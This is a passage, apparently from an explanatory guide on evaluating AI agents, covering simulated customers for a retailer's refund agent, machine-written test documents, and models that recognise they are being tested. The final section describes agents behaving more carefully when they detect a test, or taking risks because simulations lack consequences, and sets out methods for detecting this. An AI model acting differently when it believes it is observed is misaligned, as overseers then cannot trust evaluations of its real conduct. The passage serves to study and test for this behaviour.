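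The retailer can check how realistic its simulated customers are by having them act out past cases with known outcomes. If real customers often gave the wrong order number and simulated ones never do, the test is missing a common cause of wrong refunds. The retailer can also repeat the test with a different language model playing the customer. If two agents then change places in the ranking, the ranking depends on the simulated customer as well as the agents.

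Machine-written documents cause similar problems. They may be tidier than real files, with consistent names and few half-finished drafts, or they may contain clues that real files lack, such as the answers Shams found in the metadata of his test documents. These differences may explain why keyword search beat embedding search on the fictional company's files but not on public web pages. The retailer could have staff write 50 questions about its actual documents and use them to check which search method works better.

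### Models that recognise a test

An agent that notices it is being tested may behave differently from one that believes it is serving a real customer. The UK AI Security Institute saw this as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra exercise. The problem may be growing, since the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests.

A model that recognizes it is being tested could bias the result in either direction. It may follow the rules more carefully because it expects to be checked, which would make it look safer than it is. It may also take risks it would otherwise avoid because a simulation has no real consequences.

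A tester can search the trajectories for remarks such as "this looks like a test" and compare those runs with the rest. The comparison is weak because a strange scenario may cause both the remark and the bad behaviour, and a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

A better method is a controlled experiment in which the tester runs the same refund twice, once with an ordinary customer record and once with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User and order number 12345. If the agent asks for the supervisor's approval more often in the obvious version, its good behaviour depends partly on detecting a test. If it behaves the same in both, tests may not affect its behaviour, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. A shadow run on real cases can help to separate these explanations.
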